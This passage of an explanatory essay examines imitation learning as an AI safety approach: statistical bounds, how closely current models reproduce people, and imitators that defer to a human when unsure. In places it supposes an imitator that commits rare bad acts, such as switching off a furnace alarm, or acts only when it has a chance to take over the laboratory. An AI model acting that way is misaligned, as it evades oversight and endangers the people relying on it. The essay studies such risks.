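For example, with a million candidates, 10,000 records and 99 percent confidence, the squared distance is at most about 0.0037. The imitator therefore has at most about a 0.37 percent chance per project of causing an event that the scientists would never cause. This bound holds whether projects have 100 steps or 100,000, provided the records are as long as the projects.

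This is a strong result for ordinary work, but safety requires a much lower error bound, and the bound improves only in proportion to the number of records. Lowering it to one in a billion would take records of about 37 billion complete projects. A real model might do far better than the bound, but relying on that would require evidence other than the theorem.

### When no available model matches the person

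The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues make the same assumption for their imitator and admit it is unrealistic in many settings. They think it plausible that if the best available approximation rarely causes certain bad events, their imitator would rarely cause them either.

Rohatgi and colleagues give reasons to doubt this for plain log-loss training, which can miss the best approximation altogether. The simplest failure occurs because log loss infinitely penalizes a model for giving zero probability to something that happens. A precise model might match the scientist exactly, except that it gives no probability to a cleaning step she adds to one plan in a thousand. A sloppy model might write gibberish half the time but give every possible plan some probability. Once a plan with the cleaning step appears in the data, the precise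 model's penalty is infinite, so training selects the sloppy one.

Keeping every probability above zero doesn't fully solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases that meet this condition, yet the trained model's squared distance from the demonstrator grows in proportion to sequence length, even though a much closer model was available. If the closest model has a squared distance of 0.001, the trained model's can reach the order of 0.1 after 100 steps and the order of 1 after 1,000, when it bears little resemblance to the demonstrator.

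Better training could avoid this in principle, because the data contain enough information to get within a constant factor of the best model, but the known method takes too much computation to use in practice. They also modify the log-loss so that the error grows roughly in proportion to length, even in bad cases, and prove that no method that adds up penalties one step at a time can do better. For a simplified class of language model, they show that cleverer methods can't improve on this by much without an impractical amount of computation, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

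These are worst cases, and they may never arise for a large model trained on a few careful scientists. But Rohatgi and colleagues note that a mismatch could arise in language modelling when a model is too small to represent all the text on the internet, or when developers train a weak model to copy a strong one. A model with less ability than the human it imitates would be in the same position, much like the robot with its blocks.

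### Settings on a dial

The results so far work well for words, because a model choosing from a finite list can pick exactly the word the scientist would have picked. A model that sets a furnace temperature as a real number will practically never match hers exactly, so its error rate, as Ross and Bagnell define it, is close to 1 however small the differences are.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small differences between the imitator and the expert can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the expert is simple and predictable and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away quickly. The result covers every method that learns only from records of the expert's behavior, as long as the resulting imitator meets two conditions. It must be smooth, meaning that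 a slightly different situation leads to a slightly different action, and any randomness it adds must not depend on the situation.

The proof uses two systems, each with an expert who keeps it steady but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the records which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well enough will therefore destabilise one of the systems, and small errors there grow into large ones.

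In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time, a technique called action chunking. But over time, random inputs and no input both did better than every learned policy, because the system settled on its own.

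Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary behaviour cloning can avoid exponential growth in errors if the expert keeps the system steady and the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. So a scientist who has recovered from many small temperature errors is a better demonstrator than one who never makes any. If the system is unstable and the demonstrations are narrow, exponential growth may be unavoidable without further contact with the expert or the environment.

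*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in stable systems, with fairly short chunks of actions, the total error no longer depends on the length of the task. This happens because the system damps each error while the imitator carries out actions it has already chosen, so the imitator has fewer chances to react badly to its own mistakes.

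Researchers still disagree about whether that is why chunking helps real robots. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) lists rival explanations, including a policy's limited view of what happened earlier. It also describes a direct test of stability, in which researchers change one action by about the size of the trained policy's usual error, replay the remaining actions unchanged, and measure whether the resulting gap grows or shrinks. A laboratory would want this result for its furnace before letting a model choose eight temperature settings in a row without checking the thermometer in between.

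## How closely present models reproduce people

Researchers have mostly measured imitation with survey questions, psychology experiments and games, and the people imitated were usually ordinary adults. None of the studies below had a model imitate a scientist choosing her next experiment, so they provide little direct evidence about imitating experts at work. They do show how closely models can match people who pick from set answers, which should be easier.

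### Copies of particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and behavioural experiments. The researchers then gave a language model one person's material and had it predict that person's other answers, including items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

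The model got the person's answer right 60.4 percent of the time when it had only demographic facts, 69.4 percent with the interview, 69.3 percent with survey answers, and 72.8 percent with both. The most accurate model, which the researchers had also trained on other participants' self-reports and answers to the target questions, reached 75.2 percent. When the participants answered the same questions two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time.

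An earlier version of this study became known for a figure of 85 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities* explained that the models matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own. On that scale, the newer 72.8 percent becomes about 92 percent, but a model given only someone's demographics scores 76 percent, so the scale makes a rather generic copy look good. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of personalities, adds that the study compared recorded answers and didn't test whether a judge could tell the copy from the person in conversation, or whether the likeness would last.

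The results were weaker for behavior than for opinions. Interviews and surveys helped the model predict personality traits, but not choices in economic games with real stakes. The simulated people were also more rational than the real ones in those games, and neither the richer material nor the extra training reduced the difference.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They made a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's existing answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the real people and compared them with their twins on 164 kinds of response. They had registered the studies and outcomes in advance, so they couldn't pick only the favourable ones afterwards.

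The accuracy score is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833.

| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
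| A model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A model with the full set of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Once the model had 14 demographic facts about a person, hundreds of answers about them added only 0.002 to accuracy, which wasn't statistically significant. The answers did make the twins somewhat better at ranking people, for instance by how in control they felt, but the correlation was still low, at 0.2. Using other base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made little difference, and the highest correlation Peng and colleagues got from any version was 0.232.

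The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of questions. Park's team tested mainly on a famous survey, while Peng's team used many new questions, which no model could have seen in its training data. Peng's test is closer to the situation of a laboratory that wants its imitator to produce new research.

The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those the same model gave with no personal information than to those of the person it was supposed to copy. Twins of the twelve materials scientists might therefore agree with one another far more than the scientists do, which would be a problem for anyone relying on them to catch each other's mistakes.

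On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge. They also lacked some well-known human biases in new experiments. For example, people tend to stick with whatever option is already selected. The twins did this strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had read about the classic result. A copy can thus reproduce a human weakness only in the cases psychologists have written up.

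The twins were more accurate for people with more education. This is mildly encouraging for the laboratory, though the accuracy was measured on survey questions rather than expert work.

### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

*Centaur* is the most ambitious model of human choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) built it by further training the open language model Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices. They trained it to predict only the words that recorded a person's response, so it didn't learn to write experimental instructions.

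The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average log-loss on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for plain Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, while the other two gave it 56 or 57 percent. It also predicted choices better than Llama when the experimenters changed the story around a task, added a third option to a two-option gambling game, or tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

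In those tests, Centaur was always given the person's actual choices so far. An imitator running a project has to continue from its own earlier choices, which is how small copying errors compound. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a model's ability to predict a person's next choice can differ from its ability to behave like that person on its own. Suppose the left lever in a game pays best for the first half and the right lever for the second. A player pulls left 55 times, notices the change, and pulls right 45 times. A program that always predicts "same as last time" is right about 98 of the last 99 pulls, but when it plays by itself, it never changes levers.

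When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own choices in a game like this, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Llama predicted the next choice less well than Centaur but adapted more convincingly. This is the weakest of their three tests, because the comparison data came from a simple learning program rather than from people. The second test used human data from a game in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur didn't reproduce that difference. It also made more errors than people in a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training data.

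Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own choices and were satisfied with the results. In the same exploration game, it scored 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and appeared to explore in a similar way. The two teams used different statistics, which may explain some of the disagreement. The critics' measure seems more relevant for an imitator in a laboratory, because a good average score can hide a failure to react when circumstances change.

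Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. A commentator named Burr told Live Science, for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof, but had tested only four tasks and hadn't refuted the wider programme. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics also objected that Centaur recalls far too many digits and has superhuman reaction times. This is awkward for a proposal that depends on human limits, since a copy with human habits and an inhuman memory may be able to do things that no person can.

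*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. This objection matters less here than in psychology, because the safety argument concerns what the copy does. It would still matter in unfamiliar situations, where a model that had captured how people reach decisions would be more likely to decide correctly.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. AI agents developed theories from fifty experiments on Centaur's simulated participants, and the researchers then checked the theories against ten human experiments that the agents hadn't used. Theories built this way can carry over to real people, so the simulated choices must contain some information about human ones.

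### Whole populations and the effect of post-training

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 45 models could predict what share of a group would choose each answer to a question. It combined 20 datasets, covering moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and opinion surveys from more than 130 countries. A score of 100 means the model's percentages match the group's exactly, and 0 means the model does no better than giving every option the same probability.

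The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, because larger models scored higher and scores correlated closely with general knowledge in the eight models that Hu and colleagues checked. Giving a model more time to reason didn't help. The researchers suspect that long deliberation makes the answers too rational to match the quick judgements people make.

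Models predicted people's stated opinions better than their choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. They did especially badly on Machiavellianism (the tendency to manipulate others) and belief in conspiracy theories, where even the best models often did worse than treating every answer as equally likely. The models would be little help in estimating how often a group of people would deceive a colleague.

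Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had mixed effects. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after it. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agrees, but the benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a two-option question. It made models worse on more divisive questions, such as one that would split a group of scientists 70 to 30 over whether to repeat a failed measurement. Overall, better instruction-following added about 6.5 points, and the loss of variety took away about 1.7.

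Even this result may overstate how closely the assistants reproduce people. Hu and colleagues had them state percentages, such as 30 percent for one option and 70 for the other, because the assistants did much worse when scored on their own probabilities of giving each answer. An imitator acts by sampling from those probabilities. An assistant can therefore report correctly that people are divided and still give nearly the same answer every time.

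Special training can restore some of the variety, but with side effects. Centaur kept more of the spread of answers on questions that divide people than the ordinary assistant version of the same Llama model did, but it scored only 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 16.6 for the assistant. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found that models trained to match human answer distributions did well on new questions in the same domain. Results on other topics depended on how closely the topics were related, and some models lost their creative ability, which would be a serious loss in a model used to think of new experiments.

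### Chess players as a test case

Chess comes closer to expert work, and researchers can count how often a model picks the move the human played. The best-known models that imitate human players are the Maia models, which learn from games between people. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest one, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast online games. Maia-3 predicted the human's move 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for a rival model called Allie, 52.0 percent for Maia-2, and 51.6 percent for the original Maia. The test left out the first ten moves, which a model can memorise, and moves that players made with little time left.

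Nobody knows the highest possible move-matching score, so 57 percent can't be read as a little over half of a perfect imitation. Exact copies of a player often choose different moves when they sample independently. A program that always plays her favourite move can therefore match her more often than an exact copy would, even though it is a worse imitation.

Copying a particular player has proved harder than copying players of a given strength. According to *Matilda* (2026), researchers who trained the original Maia further on one player's games gained 4 to 5 percentage points, but needed at least 5,000 of those games. With around 1,000, the general model was often better. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from similar players and can make individual predictions from about 20 games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.5 percent from training Maia-2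 on individuals, and warns that move matching is a poor measure of style. A scientist may write thousands of pages in her career, but very few record the same kind of decision, so imitating her is probably more like imitating a player with 20 games.

A model can keep human habits in positions that humans wouldn't normally reach. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which studies mixed human and machine teams and is unrelated to the psychology model, paired Maia with the strong chess program Leela and chose randomly between their moves. Maia still showed most of the human biases the researchers looked for, but it was no more averse than Leela to backward moves, which people tend to overlook or avoid.

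### Imitators that outperform their demonstrators

A copy can also be better than the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They traced this to *low-temperature sampling*, in which a program exaggerates the differences between the model's probabilities before choosing. If the model gives option *i* a probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the program uses

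*p*<sub>i</sub><sup>1/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub><sup>1/T</sup>

where the temperature *T* is 1 for faithful imitation and lower for bolder choices.

Suppose each scientist picks the right next step 60 percent of the time and otherwise makes one of four different mistakes, each with a 10 percent chance. A faithful imitator is also right 60 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it's right 90 percent of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero it's almost always right. Lowering the temperature favours the most common choice, as a vote would, and here that's the right answer because the mistakes are split four ways. If 60 percent of the scientists instead make the same mistake and the rest are right, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the error rate from 60 to 69 percent.

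*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this averaging-out of errors "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources. In "skill selection", the model follows whichever expert is good at the given problem. In "skill generalization", it combines what different experts know to solve a problem that none of them could solve alone.

All this makes imitators more useful, and it weakens the claim that human ability limits them. In writing a forty-step plan, a model might always choose the step that 60 percent of the scientists would choose. Each step is ordinary, but the chance that a given scientist would write the whole plan is 0.6<sup>40</sup>, or about one in 750 million. The reassurance that people rarely produce dangerous plans applies to whole plans, and hardly anyone would have produced this one. Cohen and Hutter also relied on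 human authors being unable to write a workable plan for conquest, which is less comforting if the model can outdo each author.

Low temperatures suppress rare good acts as well as rare bad ones. If a model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to stopping an experiment because something seems wrong, and nearly all the rest to carrying on, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of stopping to about one in 100 million.

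### What it takes to rule out a rare act

The scores above measure agreement on common behaviour, but the safety argument depends on acts that people almost never commit. Maia-3's score of 57.1 percent has a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, so it would not show a change in one move per million, which is a thousand times smaller than that margin. A survey score would not show a change that small either.

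Testing for a rare act directly takes a great many trials. If an imitator commits a bad act with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below one in a million, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent when *p* equals one in a million:

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3,000,000.

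To support a limit of one bad act per million decisions, the laboratory needs about three million trials without a bad act. If one occurs, it needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second bad act. If checkers notice only half of the bad acts, it needs about six million trials with none detected. With a million copies each making a thousand decisions a day, this limit would still allow nearly a thousand bad acts daily. Supporting a limit of one in a billion takes three billion trials.

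The trials also have to be independent and resemble the situations the imitator will face. Three million versions of the same furnace problem would be very little evidence of what the imitator does with access to the company's bank account. An act that it commits only when it has an opportunity to take over the laboratory could be absent from any number of trials without that opportunity.

Comparing the imitator with its demonstrators is even harder, because it requires measuring the people too. A dozen scientists who each wrote ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need a century to produce three million pages.

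Developers can save some of this effort by using the model's probabilities. If they can specify the situation and the exact words of a bad instruction, such as one that switches off a furnace alarm, they can calculate how likely the model is to write those words without waiting for it to do so. But the model could phrase the instruction in many ways or spread it over several harmless-looking pages, so a low probability for one wording doesn't mean the model is unlikely to give the instruction in some form.

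## An imitator that asks the person when it is unsure

Testing can't rule out an act that happens once in a billion decisions. A laboratory might therefore prefer an imitator that hands a choice back to the scientist whenever it can't predict what she would do. Cohen and colleagues designed such an imitator and proved limits on its behaviour. It starts with no information about her and learns from her answers while it works, so it has no separate training phase and never needs its environment reset. It asks often at first and less often later.

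### How it chooses an action

The imitator starts with a list of models of the person. Each has a weight, which is the probability that this model is the true one. At every step the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights. If the person chose the last action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to her choice, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and statisticians call the results posterior weights. Actions the imitator chose by itself don't change them.
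2. It ranks the models by weight. It retains each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is a small positive number.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any retained model gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The imitator asks the person with the leftover probability, and she then picks the action herself.

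In symbols, if *m*(*a*) is the probability that a retained model *m* gives to action *a*, the imitator takes *a* unaided with probability π(*a*) and asks with probability θ:

π(*a*) = min<sub>m</sub> *m*(*a*)

θ = 1 − Σ<sub>a</sub> π(*a*)

Suppose a measurement has failed. The scientist can repeat it (A), change the method (B) or delete the result from the notebook (C). The imitator has three models of her, and α is 0.05.

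| | Weight | A | B | C | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Second model | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Third model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The cautious imitator | | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

The imitator retains all three models, because even the lowest weight, 0.1, is above the threshold of 0.05. It asks her half the time. It never deletes a result on its own, because two of the models assign zero probability to her doing so. An imitator that averaged the models would delete the result 5 percent of the time without asking anyone.

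If the first model is the true one, the person never deletes results, and neither does the system as a whole, including the choices she makes when asked. But the system doesn't copy her exactly. It repeats the measurement 55 percent of the time and changes the method 45 percent of the time, while she would repeat the measurement 70 percent of the time and change the method 30 percent of the time.

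If the imitator asks and she repeats the measurement, the third model's weight falls to about 0.03 and it drops out of the retained set. The next time the same choice comes up, the imitator asks only 10 percent of the time. If she deletes the result instead, the first two models' weights fall to zero, and from then on the imitator deletes results as often as the third model predicts she would.

The idea of guarding against the worst case among several plausible models came from an earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). It describes a reinforcement learner that adds models of the world to a set, most likely first, until the set covers a fixed share of its beliefs, such as 95 percent. The learner follows the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models, and defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better.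 This learner would drop a true model with 4 percent of the weight if more likely models held the other 96 percent, whereas the imitator's rule, with α at 0.01, would keep it.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator on an invented travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions: whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialities, and look good on Instagram. For each client and question, she says yes with a probability of one third, two thirds or 1. That makes twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, so the imitator needs 3<sup>12</sup>, or 531,441, models.

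A client quits once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the right set does. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore leaves the first time a recommendation lacks one.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α at 10<sup>−14</sup>, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in only about a third of the steps, so the demonstrator still had to make 4 or 5 percent of the recommendations.

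The imitator was very cautious in this example. At step 1,000 of one run, the true model assigned a probability of 2/9 to a particular set of answers for the second client, and another model assigned 1/9. The imitator retained the other model and used its 1/9, even though that model had only about a four-millionth of the true model's weight.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let *w* be the true model's weight at the start, |*A*| the number of possible actions, and θ<sub>t</sub> the probability of asking at step *t*. The first theorem limits the sum of the cubes of θ<sub>t</sub> over all future steps. On average across possible runs,

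Σ<sub>t</sub> θ<sub>t</sub><sup>3</sup> ≤ *s*, where *s* = |*A*| α<sup>−3</sup> (24/*w* + 12).

An infinite sum of this sort stays finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop completely. If it asked with probability 1/√*t* at step *t*, the sum of the cubed probabilities would stay below 3, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

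According to the second theorem, the true model stays in the retained set for the whole run with probability at least

1 − α/*w*.

The true model can drop out only if its weight falls below α. As Cohen noted in the discussion under his 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the inverse of that weight never rises on average. A weight that starts at *w* therefore has at most an α/*w* chance of ever falling to α. In the travel agency, this bound is about five in a billion.

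The third theorem concerns rare events. While the true model is in the retained set, the imitator's own probability for an action can't be higher than the person's, because the imitator uses the lowest probability that any retained model gives. Asking her adds at most θ times her probability, so at each step the system is at most 1 + θ times as likely as she is to take any given action. In the laboratory example, the system reaches this limit for changing the method, with a probability of 0.45, which is 1.5 times her 0.3. Over a whole run, the factors for each step multiply together.

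Suppose an event has probability *p* if the person acts throughout. Let *q* be the probability that it happens within *t* steps when the imitator is acting and the true model never drops out. The proof then gives

log(*q*/*p*) ≤ (*t*<sup>2</sup>*s*/*q*)<sup>1/3</sup>.

As *p* shrinks towards zero, this formula's upper bound on *q* also shrinks towards zero. So an event that is unlikely enough under the person stays unlikely under the imitator. The theorem assumes that neither the person nor the world reacts to whether she or the imitator chose an action.

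### How much protection the last theorem gives

With concrete numbers, the theorem protects against very little. For two possible actions, a starting weight of 0.1 on the true model, α = 0.01, and 1,000 steps, *s* is 504 million and *t*<sup>2</sup>*s* is about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The limit on *q* is then below 1 only if *p* is below roughly 10<sup>−34,500</sup>, and it falls to 1 percent only if *p* is below about 10<sup>−160,000</sup>.

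If the person gave both actions at least a one-in-ten chance at every step, every sequence of 1,000 actions would have a probability of at least 10<sup>−1,000</sup>. The theorem would then cover little except things she would never do. It protects against those completely, because *q* is zero when *p* is zero.

Even that protection lasts only while the true model is in the retained set, and here there is up to a 10 percent chance that it drops out at some point. The designers could reduce that chance to one in a billion by setting α to 10<sup>−10</sup>, but the limit on *q* would then be below 1 only if *p* were below 10 to the power of minus 3.5 trillion.

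At least part of the weakness comes from the proof. When the imitator is certain to ask, the person makes the choice and the event is no more likely than before, but the proof still allows its probability to double. The limit on questions is also very loose. For the travel agency, *s* is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>, although the sum of cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768.

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano asked about keeping the probability of a catastrophe only slightly above the person's. Cohen thought the approach could achieve this but hadn't proved it. He was 75 percent confident that the problem lay in the proof technique rather than the algorithm. He may be right, but a laboratory can't rely on a tighter limit until somebody proves one. The existing proof shows that an imitator can keep rare events rare in principle, but the limit it establishes is far too weak to justify putting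 the imitator in charge of dangerous equipment such as a furnace.

### How many questions it needs

Christiano also gave an example in which any safe imitator would have to ask many questions. A person who always does the same thing in the same situation faces *N* decisions, and the imitator starts with *N* equally weighted models of her. On every decision but one, a single wrong model makes a different prediction from the rest. On the remaining decision, only the true model is right, and all the others predict the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. The true model's starting weight *w* is 1/*N*, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/*w*.

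Cohen agreed with the reasoning but called the situation "preposterous" in the real world. He expected that at least half of the models that started with more weight than the true one would fail to predict the first actual paragraph of text the imitator saw. If each answer eliminates half of these models, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. When the true model's starting weight *w* is one in a million, the imitator would ask about 20 questions instead of a million. Christiano replied that this halving has to end if some wrong models predict perfectly until a chosen moment, since ordinary answers never eliminate those models.

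Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested a different rule for the case of two possible actions. It requires an upper limit ε on the total starting weight of all dangerous models and a lower limit δ on the starting weight of the true model. The system adds up the starting weights of the surviving models behind each action. If one action leads by more than ε, the system takes it, because the dangerous models don't have enough weight to create such a lead. It also takes an action if no surviving model supports the other one. Otherwise it asks the person.

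Early on, the imitator asks only when the models are almost evenly split, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each answer removes at least one model, and every model weighs at least δ. The number of questions is therefore on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ, or around 20 when ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.0001.

Christiano accepted that this settled the matter for people who always make the same choice in the same situation. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2<sup>100</sup> or more, which would make the rule useless. Nobody knows how to measure this ratio for models of a real person.

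The laboratory can at least give the imitator some data to start with. Cohen and colleagues suggest having the demonstrator choose many actions in a row before the imitator takes over, which usually greatly increases the weight on the true model. The scientists' old notebooks could serve the same purpose.

### When every model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on one of the imitator's models accurately describing the person, and often none will. The imitator asks her only when its models disagree, so if they all make the same mistake, it makes that mistake without asking.

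A change to the travel agency example shows how this could happen. Suppose the demonstrator sends one client to a Michelin-starred restaurant half the time, but every model puts the probability at 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Her first "no" eliminates 1, and each later answer doubles the odds of one remaining value against the other. She says yes and no equally often, so only chance can put either value ahead. But with α at 10<sup>−14</sup>, chance removes one of them from the retained set after about 2,200 answers on average. The remaining models then agree on a wrong probability, so the imitator stops asking about it.

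An error like that might only annoy a client. In the laboratory, the scientist may stop an experiment because the furnace smells odd. If the models receive only text and temperature readings, none of them can predict when she will do this, and they may all predict that she will carry on.

### The cost of running many models

Christiano also worried about computation. He expected efficient systems to run a single model most of the time, whereas a cautious imitator has to run every model it retains. Its rule can retain up to 1/α models, which is 10<sup>14</sup> with the travel agency's setting. That example was manageable because a computer could track the twelve probabilities separately. A laboratory that retained just a hundred models, each the size of a large language model, would need about a hundred times as much computation for every word.

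Cohen and Hutter had also accepted intractability in 2020, in exchange for their guarantee. They hoped that better shortcuts for Bayesian reasoning would eventually reduce the computation required.

### Keeping a person on call

Answering the imitator's questions also takes the scientist's time. If the imitator makes a decision every second and asks about one in a thousand, and she takes ten minutes to reply, the imitator spends more than a third of its time waiting. She might need much longer, because the theorems assume that she chooses as she would have if she had been doing the work all along. She would find it hard to answer a question about page 412 that way without reading the first 411 pages. Being asked may also make her suspicious, and so change what she chooses.

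The questions may also come at the worst time. Christiano worried that many cautious systems would stop and wait at the same moment. For example, if something unfamiliar happened to the whole power grid, every copy might ask at once.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor to ask. The agent can abstain from acting when an input looks unfamiliar, which works if enough of the inputs are fairly close to familiar ones. When every input is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to find out which actions would help. An imitator producing truly new research could spend much of its time in that position, and doing nothing isn't always safe in a laboratory, for example when a furnace needs to be turned off.

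### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A system can also ask because a situation is new, whether or not its models agree. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, analysed an agent that asks a mentor when a situation is unlike earlier ones. They assume that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to others, but less reliably the less similar they are. Even when mistakes can be irreversible, the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps, and the average amount by which its reward falls short of the mentor's also shrinks, with both approaching zero over time.

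The average shortfall per step can fall very slowly, because the total over *T* steps grows in proportion to *T*<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>, where *n* is the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. With ten dimensions, halving the average can take about 4 million times as many steps. The method also depends on a good measure of similarity, because two notebook pages can be identical except for one extra zero in a furnace temperature.

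### Practical versions in robotics

Researchers in robotics have built simpler versions. An early one, *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), used ten neural networks in place of the list of models. It let the learner act only if the networks' outputs varied little and their average was close to the expert's action. The first condition alone worked better than the second alone. It is also more useful for saving the expert's time, because checking the second requires knowing what the expert would do.

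More recent systems are designed to recognise different reasons to ask the person for help. *ThriftyDAgger*, described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), asks in new situations and in risky ones. It measures novelty by disagreement between policies, and risk by the estimated chance of completing the task. According to the survey, the method's success depends on how accurate both estimates are.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate uncertainty without several models. The method is for a robot policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It compares the policy's internal representation of a new situation with its representations of the training demonstrations. The score is near 0 when the new situation is close to well-covered demonstrations and near 1 when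 it is far from all of them.

In simulated household tasks, this score was about as good as disagreement between two separately trained policies at deciding when to hand over control, and it was up to about 50 times faster to compute. Control passed to a stronger robot policy rather than to a person. Keller and colleagues also found that the standard test mainly rewards recognising which tasks the demonstrations covered, and they caution that an unfamiliar situation doesn't necessarily lead to failure.

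*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes when a robot needs a small clarification from when it needs a person to take over. The system proposes several actions, predicts their outcomes and has a second model judge which ones fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as a further option. If one action passes, the robot carries it out. If several pass, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks for a demonstration.

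The developers set the system's pass mark by conformal prediction. They run the system on example tasks with known answers and record the lowest probability the judging model assigns to a correct option during each task. They then choose a mark low enough to keep the correct options in, say, 90 percent of the tasks. The same rate should hold for new tasks if they come from the same distribution as the examples.

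This guarantee is much easier to use than the theorem about rare events, but it covers ordinary mistakes rather than rare events. With *N* example tasks, the method can't usefully guarantee an error rate below 1/(*N* + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would take about a million examples. *INSIGHT* (2025), which also studied when robots should ask for help, found that conformal prediction was useful mainly as a baseline and that a model trained on detailed labels was more reliable.

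### Language models that ask

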